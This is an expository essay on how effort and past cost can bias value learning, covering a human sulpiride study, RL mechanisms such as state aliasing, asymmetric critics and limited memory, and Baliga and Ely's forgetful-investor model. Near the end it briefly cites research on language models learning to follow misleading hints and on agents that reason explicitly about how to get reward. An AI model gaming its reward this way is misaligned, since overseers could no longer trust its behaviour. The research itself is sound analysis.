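In *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026) separately measured how effort changes learning from good outcomes and from bad ones. They asked 42 healthy adults to choose repeatedly between two images. Choosing one image took a light squeeze of a handgrip (at least 5% of the person's maximum force), and the other took a hard squeeze (at least 44%). Each image had a 0.7 or 0.3 probability of reward, which changed without warning. Before the task, 23 participants took sulpiride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and 19 took a placebo.

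In the best-fitting model for the placebo group, harder squeezes raised the learning rate after rewards and lowered it after failures. This replicated an earlier result from the same team. In the best-fitting model for the sulpiride group, learning rates differed between rewards and failures, but effort didn't affect them.

Unequal learning rates can distort values permanently. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, show that a learner with different rates for positive and negative errors settles on an expectile, a kind of lopsided average, instead of the mean. For a reward of 1 that arrives with probability p, the long-run average estimate is

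V = α₊p / [α₊p + α₋(1 − p)],

where α₊ is the learning rate after a reward and α₋ the rate after a failure. If the two are equal, V = p. If α₊ is twice α₋, a reward that arrives half the time has an estimated value of 2/3.

The placebo group's average effort effect and the baseline learning rate from the team's simulations give a rough estimate of the size of the distortion in people. For an image with a 0.7 chance of reward, the formula gives a learned value of 0.72 after a hard squeeze and 0.70 after a light one. These values are calculated from the fitted model, not from preferences that Jarvis and colleagues measured. A guaranteed reward would show no lasting difference, because V = 1 whatever the learning rates.

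The participants still disliked effort. They were less likely to repeat a rewarded choice if it had required a hard squeeze. The experiment had no final test with the effort removed. The evidence that dopamine causes the effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The team had planned to test everyone on both the drug and the placebo, but participants changed their strategies after the first session, so the published comparison uses only that session. The comparison also relies largely on the finding that different models best fit the two groups, which were small.

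### What would give an artificial agent the same bias

A standard agent's prediction error has no term for past effort, and its step size doesn't depend on effort either. A designer could make the error grow with effort by multiplying it by 1 + κC, where C is the cost the agent has just incurred and κ sets the strength of the effect. If the reward were fixed, this would only speed up learning. Multiplying only positive errors would also create a lasting bias towards costly outcomes whenever the reward varied. Multiplying the reward would create that bias even if the reward were fixed, but the designer would then have made the bias part of the agent's goal.

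Some common training methods come close to this unintentionally. Unequal learning rates produce the effect only if they vary with effort or with something that accompanies it, because fixed rates distort the estimates for both doors equally.

Normalising rewards is a better candidate. *Reward Centering* (2024) describes subtracting the average of the observed rewards from each new reward, which speeds up learning when γ is close to 1. If the average tracks only recent rewards, a run of penalties pulls it down, and the next reward looks larger by comparison. Suppose each new reward moves the average a tenth of the way towards itself, and the agent is equally likely to start in the free or the costly five-step corridor. The doors' estimates then settle at 0.90 for red and 0.94 for blue. This gives a past-cost slope of about 0.08 that doesn't disappear with training. (Language-model training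 often compares rewards within a group of attempts instead, which does not produce this kind of contrast with the preceding steps.)

The effect depends on how quickly the average moves. If each reward moves the average only a thousandth of the way toward that reward, the gap between the doors shrinks from 0.04 to 0.0005. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested a version that adjusts the average using prediction errors, which improved average performance in simulated robot control and Atari games. Penalties that the agent already expects should barely move such an average, so it should produce little or no contrast. Length again complicates the simple version, because if one free corridor has one step and the other has five, the longer wait since the last reward is enough to produce a gap of 0.09.

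Stopping training early can leave the agent preferring either door. In most tasks the agent can choose where to go, so it will visit a costly outcome less often. After 30 visits to the red door and ten to the blue one, a table-based agent's estimates would be 0.96 and 0.65, and it would prefer red. But designers sometimes start estimates too high to encourage exploration. If both started at 2, the same visits would leave them at 1.04 and 1.35, and the agent would prefer blue because it had fewer chances to correct that estimate. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (2026) derives a slower guaranteed rate of decline for overestimates than for underestimates in Q-learning. This gives some reason to expect overestimates to last longer, although individual training runs need not follow that pattern.

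A temporary error in the critic can also have a permanent effect on the actor, because the critic's estimate is the baseline for judging the actor's results. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that if the baseline is too low, almost any action seems better than expected, so the actor commits to whatever it happens to try first. In their simplest test, one option gave a reward of 1, the other gave 0, and the baseline was −1. Between 5% and 22% of runs, depending on the step size, got stuck on the option that gave 0.

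If shared features lower the critic's estimate at the end of a costly path, the actor could commit too early there in the same way. It would then be more likely to keep its first choice there than after a less costly path, even if that choice was poor. Using an accurate value function as the baseline reduces this risk, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that such a baseline can ensure that one common type of policy-gradient method finds the best policy.

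## How state aliasing and bootstrapping misplace the cost of a path

The proof that exact learning ignores past costs doesn't cover state aliasing, in which different situations look the same to the agent and share one value estimate. Aliasing can make the agent overvalue or undervalue a costly path, depending on which situations look the same.

### Learning from outcomes and learning from estimates

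How badly the cost of a path is misplaced depends on how the agent learns. Monte Carlo estimation waits until the run ends, then averages the returns that followed each observation. One-step bootstrapping uses only the next reward and the agent's estimate for the next observation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between them. A full return is right on average but noisy, because it adds up many random rewards. A one-step target is much less noisy, but it is biased as long as the next estimate is wrong. Normally this bias shrinks as the estimates improve.

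Some of the bias is permanent under aliasing. When two paths lead to states that look the same, a one-step learner passes the same estimate back along both paths, so the estimate doesn't reflect differences in what happens afterward.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, illustrate this with two rooms. A treasure is behind the left door and a tiger is behind the right. The doors are labelled, but both rooms are completely dark, and the agent remembers only its latest observation. Outside, it can enter or switch to the other door. Once inside, it stays forever, earning 1 per step in the treasure room and nothing in the tiger room.

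Suppose that the agent always enters and that γ is 0.9. The left door is then worth 9 and the right door is worth 0. The agent is in each room equally often, so its estimate for "dark" is the average, 5. One-step bootstrapping therefore gives both doors the same value, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The best policy is to swap at the right door and enter at the left one, which needs no memory, but these estimates don't show that the left door is better.

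More training doesn't help. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that, under standard conditions, one-step learning still converges when states are aliased. But the values it converges to would be correct in a different environment, where the next observation is drawn at random according to how often it follows the current one.

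They also showed that confusing two states can make an agent lose any amount of reward. In their example, the two states look the same but call for different actions. The right action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one loses R and leaves it where it was. An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and loses R on every other step. An agent that picks at random breaks even on average.

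### Two corridors that look alike

Suppose a red sign marks the entrance to a corridor that costs 0.1 to walk, and a blue sign marks the entrance to one that costs 0.5. Both lead to a reward of 1. The agent can tell the signs apart, but the corridors look identical inside and it remembers nothing. It starts at each sign equally often, stepping inside is free, and there is no discounting. (The figures for these corridors, and for the merging paths below, are calculations and not experimental results.)

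The true values are 0.9 at the red sign and 0.5 at the blue one. Inside the corridors, the agent has one estimate for both, which settles at the average of 0.7. One-step bootstrapping assigns that value to both signs, so the agent overvalues the higher-cost corridor by 0.2 and undervalues the lower-cost one by 0.2.

The blue sign's estimate, taken alone, resembles the predicted bias. The agent would refuse an offer of 0.6 to leave that sign, even though the walk is worth only 0.5. But it doesn't prefer the costly corridor, because its estimate for both signs is 0.7.

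Changing how often the agent visits each corridor changes the shared estimate, but the agent still gives both corridors the same value. Singh and colleagues point out that what an agent learns under aliasing depends on the policy it follows during training. If three quarters of the runs start at the red sign, the shared estimate rises to 0.8, which is 0.3 too high for the costly corridor.

Learning from observed rewards breaks the tie in favour of the cheap corridor. With a lookahead parameter of λ, the estimates at the signs are 0.7 + 0.2λ for red and 0.7 − 0.2λ for blue, so no setting of λ makes the agent prefer blue.

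The error at the signs also concerns remaining cost, since the agent hasn't incurred any cost yet. To isolate past cost, suppose the short corridor takes one step and the long one takes five, each step costs 0.1, and every position looks the same. One-step bootstrapping again gives a value of 0.7 everywhere. At the last position in each corridor, the agent has one step left. It has already incurred a cost of 0.4 in the long corridor and none in the short one, but its estimate is the same in both, so the past-cost slope is zero.

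If anything, this agent gives up too easily after a long walk, which is the opposite of the mistake made by a person who honours sunk costs. The true value of continuing down the long corridor rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.9 at the last position, while the agent's estimate stays at 0.7. At the last position, it would accept an offer of 0.8 to leave and lose 0.1.

### Two paths that merge

Aliasing can also hide a difference in payoff. Suppose that the agent can tell a cheap path from a costly one, but both lead to a hall that looks the same whichever way the agent came. What it finds beyond the hall depends on the path it took. The cheap path costs 0.1 and leads to a payoff of 0, while the costly path costs 0.5 and leads to a payoff of 1. If the agent takes each path equally often, its estimate for the hall is 0.5. A one-step learner then subtracts each path's cost from 0.5:

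| Path | Cost | Payoff | True value | One-step estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| Costly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| **With the payoffs swapped** | | | | | |
| Cheap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Costly | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

With the original payoffs, the agent prefers the low-cost path even though the costly one is better by 0.6, which is the reverse of the predicted bias. With the payoffs swapped, the agent overvalues the costly path by 0.5, a large error in the predicted direction, but still chooses the low-cost path.

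The estimates are the same in both halves of the table because the agent has learned each path's cost correctly but not its payoff. The paths' estimates always differ by 0.4, the difference in their costs, whatever the payoffs are and however often the agent takes each path, so practice doesn't correct the mistake. If the agent takes the lower-cost path nine times out of ten with the original payoffs, the hall's estimate falls to 0.1 and the paths' estimates to 0.0 and −0.4, so it still prefers the lower-cost path.

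Singh and colleagues describe an example with merging paths like these but no costs. Two observations lead to places that look the same, but only one of the two observations reliably leads to a payoff of 2. One-step learning gives both observations the same value, while Monte Carlo estimation finds the right values as long as every run ends at a goal.

Intermediate values of λ give results between these. With the original payoffs, the estimates are 0.4 − 0.5λ for the cheap path and 0.5λ for the costly one, so the agent chooses correctly once λ is above 0.4. A longer hall requires a higher λ. If the hall has n positions, all shared by both paths, the payoff the agent actually received has a weight of λⁿ in the path's estimate, so λⁿ must exceed 0.4. With ten positions, λ has to be above 0.91. A λ of 0.95 is high enough for 17 positions but not for 18.

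### What a preference for the costly outcome would need

State aliasing pulls a value estimate towards the average of all the situations that share it. This raises the estimate for a costly outcome if the other situations are better and lowers it if they are worse. The outcome's own past cost doesn't enter the calculation, so aliasing has no built-in tendency to favour costly outcomes.

An agent can still learn to prefer what was costly to reach if certain situations look alike to it. Suppose the cheap path leads to its own door, which gives a reward of 1, and the agent correctly values the path at 0.9 after costs. The costly path also leads to a reward of 1, but through a hall that looks identical to the end of a third path, where the reward is 3. If the agent visits both equally often, it values the hall at 2 and the costly path at 1.5 after costs, so it prefers the costly path to the cheap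 one. It would also choose the hall over the cheap door if it could reach either at no cost, which is the preference the two-door test is meant to detect.

But if the third path's reward were −1, the hall's estimate would be 0 and the agent would avoid it. The preference comes from the third path's reward, not from the second path's cost. Aliasing would favour costly outcomes in general only if they looked the same as better outcomes more often than low-cost ones did. That could happen in an environment where the best outcomes are usually hard to reach, but there past cost would also be useful evidence about what an agent has found.

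The agent must also be able to tell the red and blue doors apart, because doors that looked identical would share one estimate and give it no basis for a preference. If the doors looked different from each other and from everything else, each would have its own estimate, and both would reach 1 with enough training. A lasting bias therefore requires partial aliasing, in which a door shares some features with other situations but keeps some of its own. The earlier model in which a door shares part of its value with its corridor meets this condition, and there too the direction of the bias depended on which features carried over to the test.

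### A critic that knows more than the actor

Designers can remove this bias by giving the critic information that the actor lacks. This is practical when training takes place in a simulator, because the full state is available there and the agent doesn't use the critic after training. In the merging-paths example, a critic that received the agent's path as input would learn the true values of −0.1 and 0.5.

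Lambrechts and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error of an ordinary critic and of a critic that receives both the full state and the agent's memory. Only the ordinary critic's bound includes an aliasing term, which measures how much inferences about the hidden state from the agent's memory differ from those based on its full history.

The aliasing term also shrinks if the ordinary critic uses more observed rewards before it bootstraps. If the mismatch stays constant and γ is 0.9, moving from one step to ten reduces the term by about 85%, calculated from their formula. The term is part of an upper bound, however, so it limits how large the error can be but doesn't show how large it is. The better-informed critic's value estimates can also depend on things the actor can't observe, which may make them harder for the actor to learn from.

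Giving the critic the state without the agent's memory causes the reverse problem, which Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, call history aliasing. In one of their tasks, an agent has to leave a set of rooms by the good exit, and a beacon's colour shows which exit is good. An agent that has looked at the beacon is in a better position than one in the same place that hasn't, but the state of the rooms is the same for both.

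Suppose the good exit gives a reward of 1 and the bad one −1. An agent that has seen the beacon can expect 1, and one that has to guess can expect 0. A critic that receives only the state, and meets both cases equally often, will value both at 0.5, so it undervalues the position of the agent that looked. This error is easy to confuse with correctly ignoring past cost. The critic should ignore the effort of looking, but the agent still has the information it gained, which affects its future rewards.

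### A control problem with an exact solution

The corridor examples hold the agent's behaviour fixed or nearly fixed. The damage can be greater when an actor also learns from the critic's errors. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculated this damage exactly for one small control problem.

The problem resembles keeping a boat on a straight line while an unseen current pushes it sideways. The agent observes the boat's distance from the line, v, and chooses how hard to push back, u. The current, z, changes at random and also responds to v. The boat moves according to

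dv = (z + u) dt,

and the running cost is v² + u², so the agent pays both for being off the line and for using the engine. It acts 20 times per unit of time, and the current's influence lasts for about one unit. The policy is u = −kv plus some random exploration, and the agent has to learn the gain k, which sets how hard it steers back.

Gözel separates two reasons why such an agent might do badly. It may be unable to represent a good policy, or it may fail to learn one that it can represent. The best possible controller, which estimates the current from all past observations, has an average cost of 0.1989. The best policy that responds only to the present value of v has a gain of 1.65 and a cost of 0.2196, which is 10.4% higher. Being unable to see the current is therefore not a serious handicap in itself.

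With a one-step critic, the average update to the policy reaches zero only when the gain is 24.8, 15 times the best value. The cost at that gain is 0.2964, 35% higher than that of the best policy the agent could have learned.

The critic's estimate is quadratic in v, as is the true value function, so the error comes from the data rather than the critic's formula. In the long run, the current adds back on average exactly as much movement as the steering removes, so v changes slowly and a boat that is off the line tends to stay off it for a while. Because the critic has no input for the current, it treats this persistence as a property of being off the line and overestimates the cost of being there.

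The size of the error follows from the critic's estimate of curvature, which is how steeply the expected future cost rises as the boat moves away from the line:

θ = h(1 + k²)m² / (m² − βx²)

Here h is the time between actions, m is the average of v², x is the average product of two consecutive readings of v, and β is the discount factor per step. When consecutive readings are almost the same, x is close to m, so the denominator is close to zero and θ becomes very large. At the best gain, the critic's curvature is 16.7, while the correct value is 1.11. According to the formula, this implies a correlation of more than 0.99 between consecutive readings.

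The actor responds to the inflated curvature by steering harder. Steering harder doesn't remove the error, so the gain keeps rising until the engine cost outweighs the error. When Gözel gave the critic the full state, the average update was zero at the best gain, as it should be.

These results describe average updates, and there is no proof that an actual learner ends up at a gain of 24.8. Six simulated learners that started at the best gain all moved away from it. After 1.2 million steps they had reached about 4.8, short of the 6.0 predicted from the average updates.

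The result shows a bias from aliasing, not a past-cost bias. The agent works far too hard because it overestimates the cost of being off the line, not because effort makes the outcome seem more valuable. The hidden variable is the current rather than anything the agent has spent, and the agent never chooses between equal outcomes that it reached at different costs. The result is relevant here because it shows that a critic with the right formula can still be wrong by a factor of 15, and that the actor can make the consequences worse instead of correcting them.

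### How far ahead is far enough

Raising λ removes almost all of Gözel's learning gap, but only when λ is close to 1. At λ = 0.9, the predicted cost is still 33% above that of the best available policy, and at 0.95 it is barely lower. Most of the improvement happens between 0.98 and 0.99, with the excess falling from 23% at 0.984 to about 1.5% at 0.99.

The excess falls by half at a λ of about 0.985, where the agent uses roughly 59 steps of observed costs before relying on its own estimate. That is about three times as long as the current's influence lasts. In the other versions of the problem that Gözel tried, this ratio ranged from 1.9 to 3.4. The same λ can therefore be safe in one environment and harmful in another. At λ = 0.97, the predicted excess is 29.6% in the standard problem but 3.9% if the current's influence fades twice as fast. Similarly, a longer shared stretch in the hall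 where the two paths merge requires a higher λ.

Older experiments also favoured longer lookahead. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* studied eligibility traces, which spread each correction back over recently visited states and are a standard way of implementing λ. It found that agents without memory could learn the best policy available to them using traces cut off after a fixed number of steps.

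A natural alternative is to give the agent a memory, so that fewer situations look the same. Gözel tested this by training neural-network agents on the boat problem with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. Some agents received only the latest reading of v. Others received the last 32 readings, which cover 1.6 times the duration of the current's influence and contain enough information to estimate it. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. The median costs were:

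| | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for an agent without memory | 0.292 | 0.223 |
| Trained on the latest reading | 0.318 | 0.234 |
| Trained on the last 32 readings | 0.317 | 0.227 |

The results depended heavily on λ and hardly at all on the history. No run of either kind achieved a cost below 0.2196, the cost of the best policy without memory, although an agent that used its 32 readings well should have been able to. The same program found the best policy when it received the full state, so the failure was not due to a general fault in the training code.

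Gözel had expected that the agents at λ = 0.9 failed because they stopped exploring too early. But in further runs with the amount of exploration held fixed, all five agents at λ = 0.9 still moved away from the good policy, while four of the five at λ = 0.99 stayed close to it. This counts against that explanation.

The evidence on memory is narrower than the evidence on λ, because it comes from one family of problems and one training program. Gözel got the opposite result in a shorter run of an earlier program, where agents that received the history reached the best memoryless policy at λ = 0.9. Gözel did not test recurrent networks, which carry a learned summary of the past from one step to the next.

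*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* trained recurrent agents with a method that makes their memory more useful. Each agent has two critics with different settings of λ. The setting affects the final values only when relevant information is missing, so a lasting difference between the critics' values indicates a gap in the agent's memory. Training adjusts the memory to reduce that difference. In the merging-paths example, critics with λ = 0 and λ = 1 would value the lower-cost path at 0.4 and −0.1. On four tasks that require memory, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, these agents did better than ordinary recurrent ones.

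Comparing the critics can miss some cases of aliasing. In one task built to defeat this comparison, the hidden differences cancel exactly, so every observation has an expected return of zero and the critics' estimates match even though the agent lacks information it needs. Adding a small, randomly chosen memory usually revealed the problem.

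## How past cost becomes a signal of quality when memory is limited

An agent that has forgotten why it pursued an outcome may still know how much it cost to reach. If the agent accepts high costs only for outcomes that look promising, a high past cost is evidence that this outcome looked promising. A forgetful agent may therefore be right to expect more from an outcome that was costly to reach, at least in the environment where it trained. Because the agent relies on past cost directly, the direction of the error is easier to predict than under state aliasing, where an outcome's own past cost played no part in the error.

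### Forgetting the quality and remembering the cost

Suppose that each corridor leads to a prize whose quality can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. At the entrance, the agent sees the quality and also the cost of the walk, C, which is unrelated to the quality. It can walk to the prize or leave with nothing. By the time it reaches the door, it has forgotten the quality but still knows what it paid. (The example is invented, and its figures are calculations, not experimental results.)

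The agent should enter only if the quality exceeds C. The prizes it walks to therefore have qualities spread evenly between C and 1, averaging (1 + C)/2. This average is 0.6 after a walk that cost 0.2, and 0.9 after a walk that cost 0.8. A value learner that can observe the cost will learn these averages, because they are the mean rewards it receives at the door.

These estimates lead to good decisions in training. If the agent gets an unexpected offer of 0.7 to leave the door, it should accept after a cost of 0.2 and refuse after a cost of 0.8. This is consistent with the Bellman equation because the agent can't observe everything that affects its future, and the cost is evidence about the part it can't observe. An agent that remembered the quality wouldn't need that evidence. It would refuse an offer of 0.7 for a prize of 0.75, whatever the walk had cost.

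Now suppose that a tester assigns corridors at random and the agent has to walk down whichever one it gets. The average quality is then 0.5 at every cost, but the agent still applies the rule it learned:

| Cost of the walk | Learned estimate | True average in the test | Overvaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The past-cost slope is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.5. After the costly walk, the agent refuses an offer of 0.7 for a prize worth 0.5 on average.

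A past-cost slope compares outcomes with equal futures, and by that standard this agent is biased and loses reward as a result. It could also fairly be called unbiased, because it makes the best possible use of the information in its memory, and the test breaks a relationship between cost and quality that held throughout training. Showing the agent the quality again at the door should remove the slope if cost is only a substitute for the forgotten quality, but not if the agent prefers costly outcomes as such.

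This mechanism doesn't predict a preference in the original two-door test. The agent never chose its corridor, and each door always gave a reward of 1, so cost carried no information about reward. The agent had also opened both doors many times, so it didn't need cost to estimate their value. Using cost as evidence should matter more when the agent is partway through something whose value it doesn't know and must decide whether to continue. The mechanism therefore explains a refusal to quit better than a later free choice between familiar rewards.

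### Baliga and Ely's forgetful investor

*Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) models this idea with an investor who makes two decisions about a project. The investor first learns the project's expected value, X, and the cost of starting it, c₁, and decides whether to start. An investor who starts then learns the cost of finishing, c₂, and decides whether to pay it to receive X. By then the investor remembers c₁ but not X.

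With a perfect memory, the investor would finish whenever c₂ was no more than X, and c₁ would make no difference. Without one, the best rule is to finish whenever c₂ is no more than the average value of the projects worth starting at that c₁. Call this limit L, and call the lowest value worth starting M. Each depends on the other:

M = c₁/F(L) + E[c₂ | c₂ ≤ L]

L = E[X | X ≥ M]

F(L) is the probability that the finishing cost is within the limit. According to the first equation, a project barely worth starting must cover its average finishing cost plus its starting cost, and the starting cost counts for more if the investor may never finish.

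Baliga and Ely prove that if c₁ and X are independent, a higher starting cost raises L, so the investor becomes more willing to finish. They call this the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after they knew it would lose money. The result holds even if several pairs of M and L satisfy the equations. A higher starting cost can't move the investor to a pair with a lower L, because it reduces profit most for strategies that start the most projects. If a strategy that starts fewer projects was at least as profitable as another before the rise, it is more profitable afterwards.

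For a numerical case, let X and c₂ both be uniform between 0 and 1. Solving the two equations gives

L = (1 + √(1 + 6c₁)) / 3,

which is about 0.75 when starting costs 0.1 and 0.95 when it costs 0.4. Consider a project worth 0.9, which the investor would start at either price. An investor with a perfect memory would finish it 90% of the time in both cases. The forgetful one finishes it 75% of the time after paying 0.1 and 95% of the time after paying 0.4. The first figure includes cases where the investor abandons a project that would have repaid the remaining cost, and the second includes cases where the investor finishes at a loss.

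Baliga and Ely also find the Concorde effect in an investor who plans less carefully, naively expecting to finish every project and discovering the memory problem only later. Even a vague memory of the cost is useful to the investor as long as the memory of the value is imperfect. The investor can also be an organisation. A manager who takes over a half-built project may find every invoice in the files but no record of why the predecessor thought it was a good idea.

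Their model also implies that this bias is hard to identify from records of past behaviour. If an observer can't measure X exactly, even a rational investor with a perfect memory will appear to show the Concorde effect, because the expensive projects that went ahead were better ones. Likewise, finding in training logs that an agent persists more after costly starts is weak evidence of the bias unless the experimenter assigned the costs.

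### When a high cost is bad news

High past cost can also be a bad sign. Baliga and Ely cite a survey in which petroleum geologists said whether they would keep exploring after drilling one to four dry wells. The more dry wells they had drilled, the less willing they were to go on. A project that is expensive to start may also be expensive to run, which lowers its eventual profit. An investor who has forgotten the original forecast should then take a high starting cost as a reason to give up. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect.

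The investor's choosiness can make costly projects better than they would otherwise be while the underlying relationship between cost and value makes them worse, and either effect can be stronger. In one of Baliga and Ely's examples, the average value of the available projects is 1/c₁, where c₁ is the starting cost, so it falls steeply at first and then levels off. Finishing costs average 1. Solving their equations numerically shows that the highest finishing cost the investor will accept is 5.2 when c₁ is 0.25, 2.9 when c₁ is 1, and 6.2 when c₁ is 5. As the starting cost rises, the investor becomes less willing to finish at first, then more willing.

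The corridors allow a simpler version. Suppose that quality is uniform between 0 and a maximum that falls by k for every unit of cost. The agent still enters only when quality exceeds cost, so the average quality of the prizes it reaches is halfway between C and the maximum. The slope of its learned estimates is then

(1 − k) / 2.

With k = 0 the slope is the original 0.5. At k = 1 the two effects cancel, and at k = 2 the slope is −0.5. In the last case, for example, if the maximum is 2.1 at a cost of 0.2 and 0.9 at a cost of 0.8, the estimates at the door are 1.15 and 0.85, so the agent expects less from the costly corridor.

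If the agent could not choose which corridors to walk down, the slope would be −k/2, which is negative for any positive k. So the slope's sign depends on how cost and quality are correlated among the outcomes the agent reaches in training. That correlation can be positive even when cost and quality are unrelated among all available outcomes.

It isn't obvious which sign is more common in practice. An agent that picks its own tasks and skips the unpromising ones should learn a positive relationship. One that has to attempt every task it receives may learn a negative one, because a long series of failed attempts often means that the task is beyond it. (How long it has been trying can also be a clue to how much work is left, which is a separate matter from quality.)

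### An experiment with business students

Baliga and Ely tested the theory on 100 MBA students. Each project was worth 7 or 12 points and cost 1 or 6 to start and 1 or 10 to finish. The three amounts were random and independent, so the theory predicts a Concorde effect.

To make the students forget, the researchers showed them two possible values for each project and highlighted the real one. The students decided whether to start each of the 20 projects before they decided whether to finish any of them. When they came back to a project, they saw what they had paid to start it and the same two values, without the highlighting. A student who saw 7 and 12 had to remember which was right, while one who saw 12 twice didn't need to remember the value.

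The interesting cases are those where finishing cost 10. A student who had paid 6 to start could work out that the project must be worth 12, since a project worth 7 could at best break even after that outlay. That student should finish. A student who had paid 1 couldn't tell, because both kinds of project were worth starting at that price. The average value was 9.5, so that student should stop. The students actually finished this often:

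| What the screen showed | After paying 1 | After paying 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both values 12 | 90% (118 of 131) | 58% (46 of 80) |
| One value 7, the other 12 | 34% (71 of 210) | 43% (40 of 94) |

When the students knew the value, they were 33 percentage points less likely to finish after the higher starting cost, a strong pro-rata bias. When they had to rely on memory, they were 9 points more likely to finish, but this difference is not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18). The change of about 41 points between the two conditions is significant. Attributing that change to memory assumes that the pro-rata tendency was equally strong in both conditions.

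Baliga and Ely also separately analyzed the students who had always finished when they knew the project was worth 12. Under the memory constraint, this group finished 32% of projects after paying 1 and 50% after paying 6, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The sample is small, with 44 decisions in the high-cost group. Students who inferred all they could from the starting cost would have finished every project after paying 6 and none after paying 1, so most students in this group used the starting cost much less than they should have.

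The theory predicts no bias among students who knew the value, but Quartz's *There's actually reason to throw good money after bad* reports that Baliga and Ely were surprised to find one. Baliga compares it to a drug company that wants to charge $5 for a pill that costs pennies to make, because the research was expensive. They suggest that people bring a rule from ordinary life, where a large early bill often means the whole project is over budget, and apply it even when they have all the information they need.

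If that is right, the proposed remedy for the forgetful agent, showing it the prize's quality at the door, might not work immediately. It would remove the slope in an agent that recalculates its estimate from everything it can see. But if the agent has learned a habit of treating high cost as a sign of a good prize, the slope might persist until further training corrected the habit.

### What a recurrent agent would have to forget

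A recurrent network could end up in the investor's position if its summary of the past kept the running cost and lost the first impression. Three conditions have to hold. The agent must be able to observe or reconstruct what it has paid, it must have lost the information that led it to enter, and cost must go together with quality among the outcomes it reached in training. In the corridor example, with costs of 0.2 and 0.8 equally common at the entrance, removing any one of these conditions removes the slope. The table gives the agent's average estimates when a tester then assigns the corridors:

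| Agent and training | After paying 0.2 | After paying 0.8 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Agent can't tell what it paid | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Agent remembers the quality | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Corridors assigned at random in training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first condition is easy to meet. A step counter, a display of the remaining budget or the length of a transcript gives the agent its past cost at every step. The quality may appear only once, at the start, and the network then has to remember it for the whole walk. It is therefore plausible that a network forgets the quality while still knowing the cost, but this is a conjecture about trained networks. Training also favors remembering the quality over relying on cost, if the network can learn to do so. In the example, a critic that knows the cost has about a quarter less squared error than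 one that knows neither cost nor quality, while remembering the quality would remove the error altogether.

The bias should therefore be largest when the walk is long or the first impression is hard to store, and should shrink as memory improves. An agent that remembers the quality in four runs out of five and relies on cost in the fifth would have an average slope of 0.1.

### Learning to rely on a correlate

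Whether reinforcement learning makes a network rely on something merely because it goes together with reward is easier to test. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a fixed trait of a model's answers, it reduces to

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, rises when answers that show it more strongly become more probable, even if the reward isn't defined in terms of the trait. For the forgetful agent, the trait could be "carries on after a costly walk", which training would reinforce as long as costly walks tended to end well.

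Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. Across separate runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then gave the trained models hints that were always wrong. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong hints, while those trained with less accurate hints, or none, were barely affected.

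The forgetful agent would have to do much the same thing, learning a cue because it was informative in training and then following it after it no longer was. Models trained on hints that were right half the time still followed them nearly always. If relying on cost works the same way, a modest correlation between cost and quality could cause a modest error in the agent's value estimates but a very large one in its choices.

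The experiment provides less evidence about when the sign would reverse. In a simulation with a simple table of answers, a trait that was negatively correlated with quality became rarer, as the equation requires. But hints that were right only 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing, had almost no measured effect on the language model. A hint in the prompt is also easier to use than a cost the agent has to track.

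### Whether varied training removes the shortcut

Varied training can remove a shortcut when the agent has better information to use. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the runs and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to head for the top-left region, collecting the cheese if it was on the way. Later in training, it went straight to the cheese. This agent could learn to use the cheese's actual position, but a forgetful agent at the door has no such alternative unless its memory improves.

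Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis about agents that reason explicitly about how to get reward. A commenter on that post adds that this holds only if the general strategy transfers between environments more easily than the agent can learn each environment's own skills.

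Training in varied environments could strengthen or weaken the rule "expect more from outcomes that were costly to reach." If costly outcomes are better in nearly all of the environments, the rule works across them, and variety could entrench it. For that to happen, the network would also have to represent cost in a similar way everywhere, whether it is measured in steps in a maze or tokens in a transcript. Variety should weaken the rule only if the relationship between cost and quality also varies.

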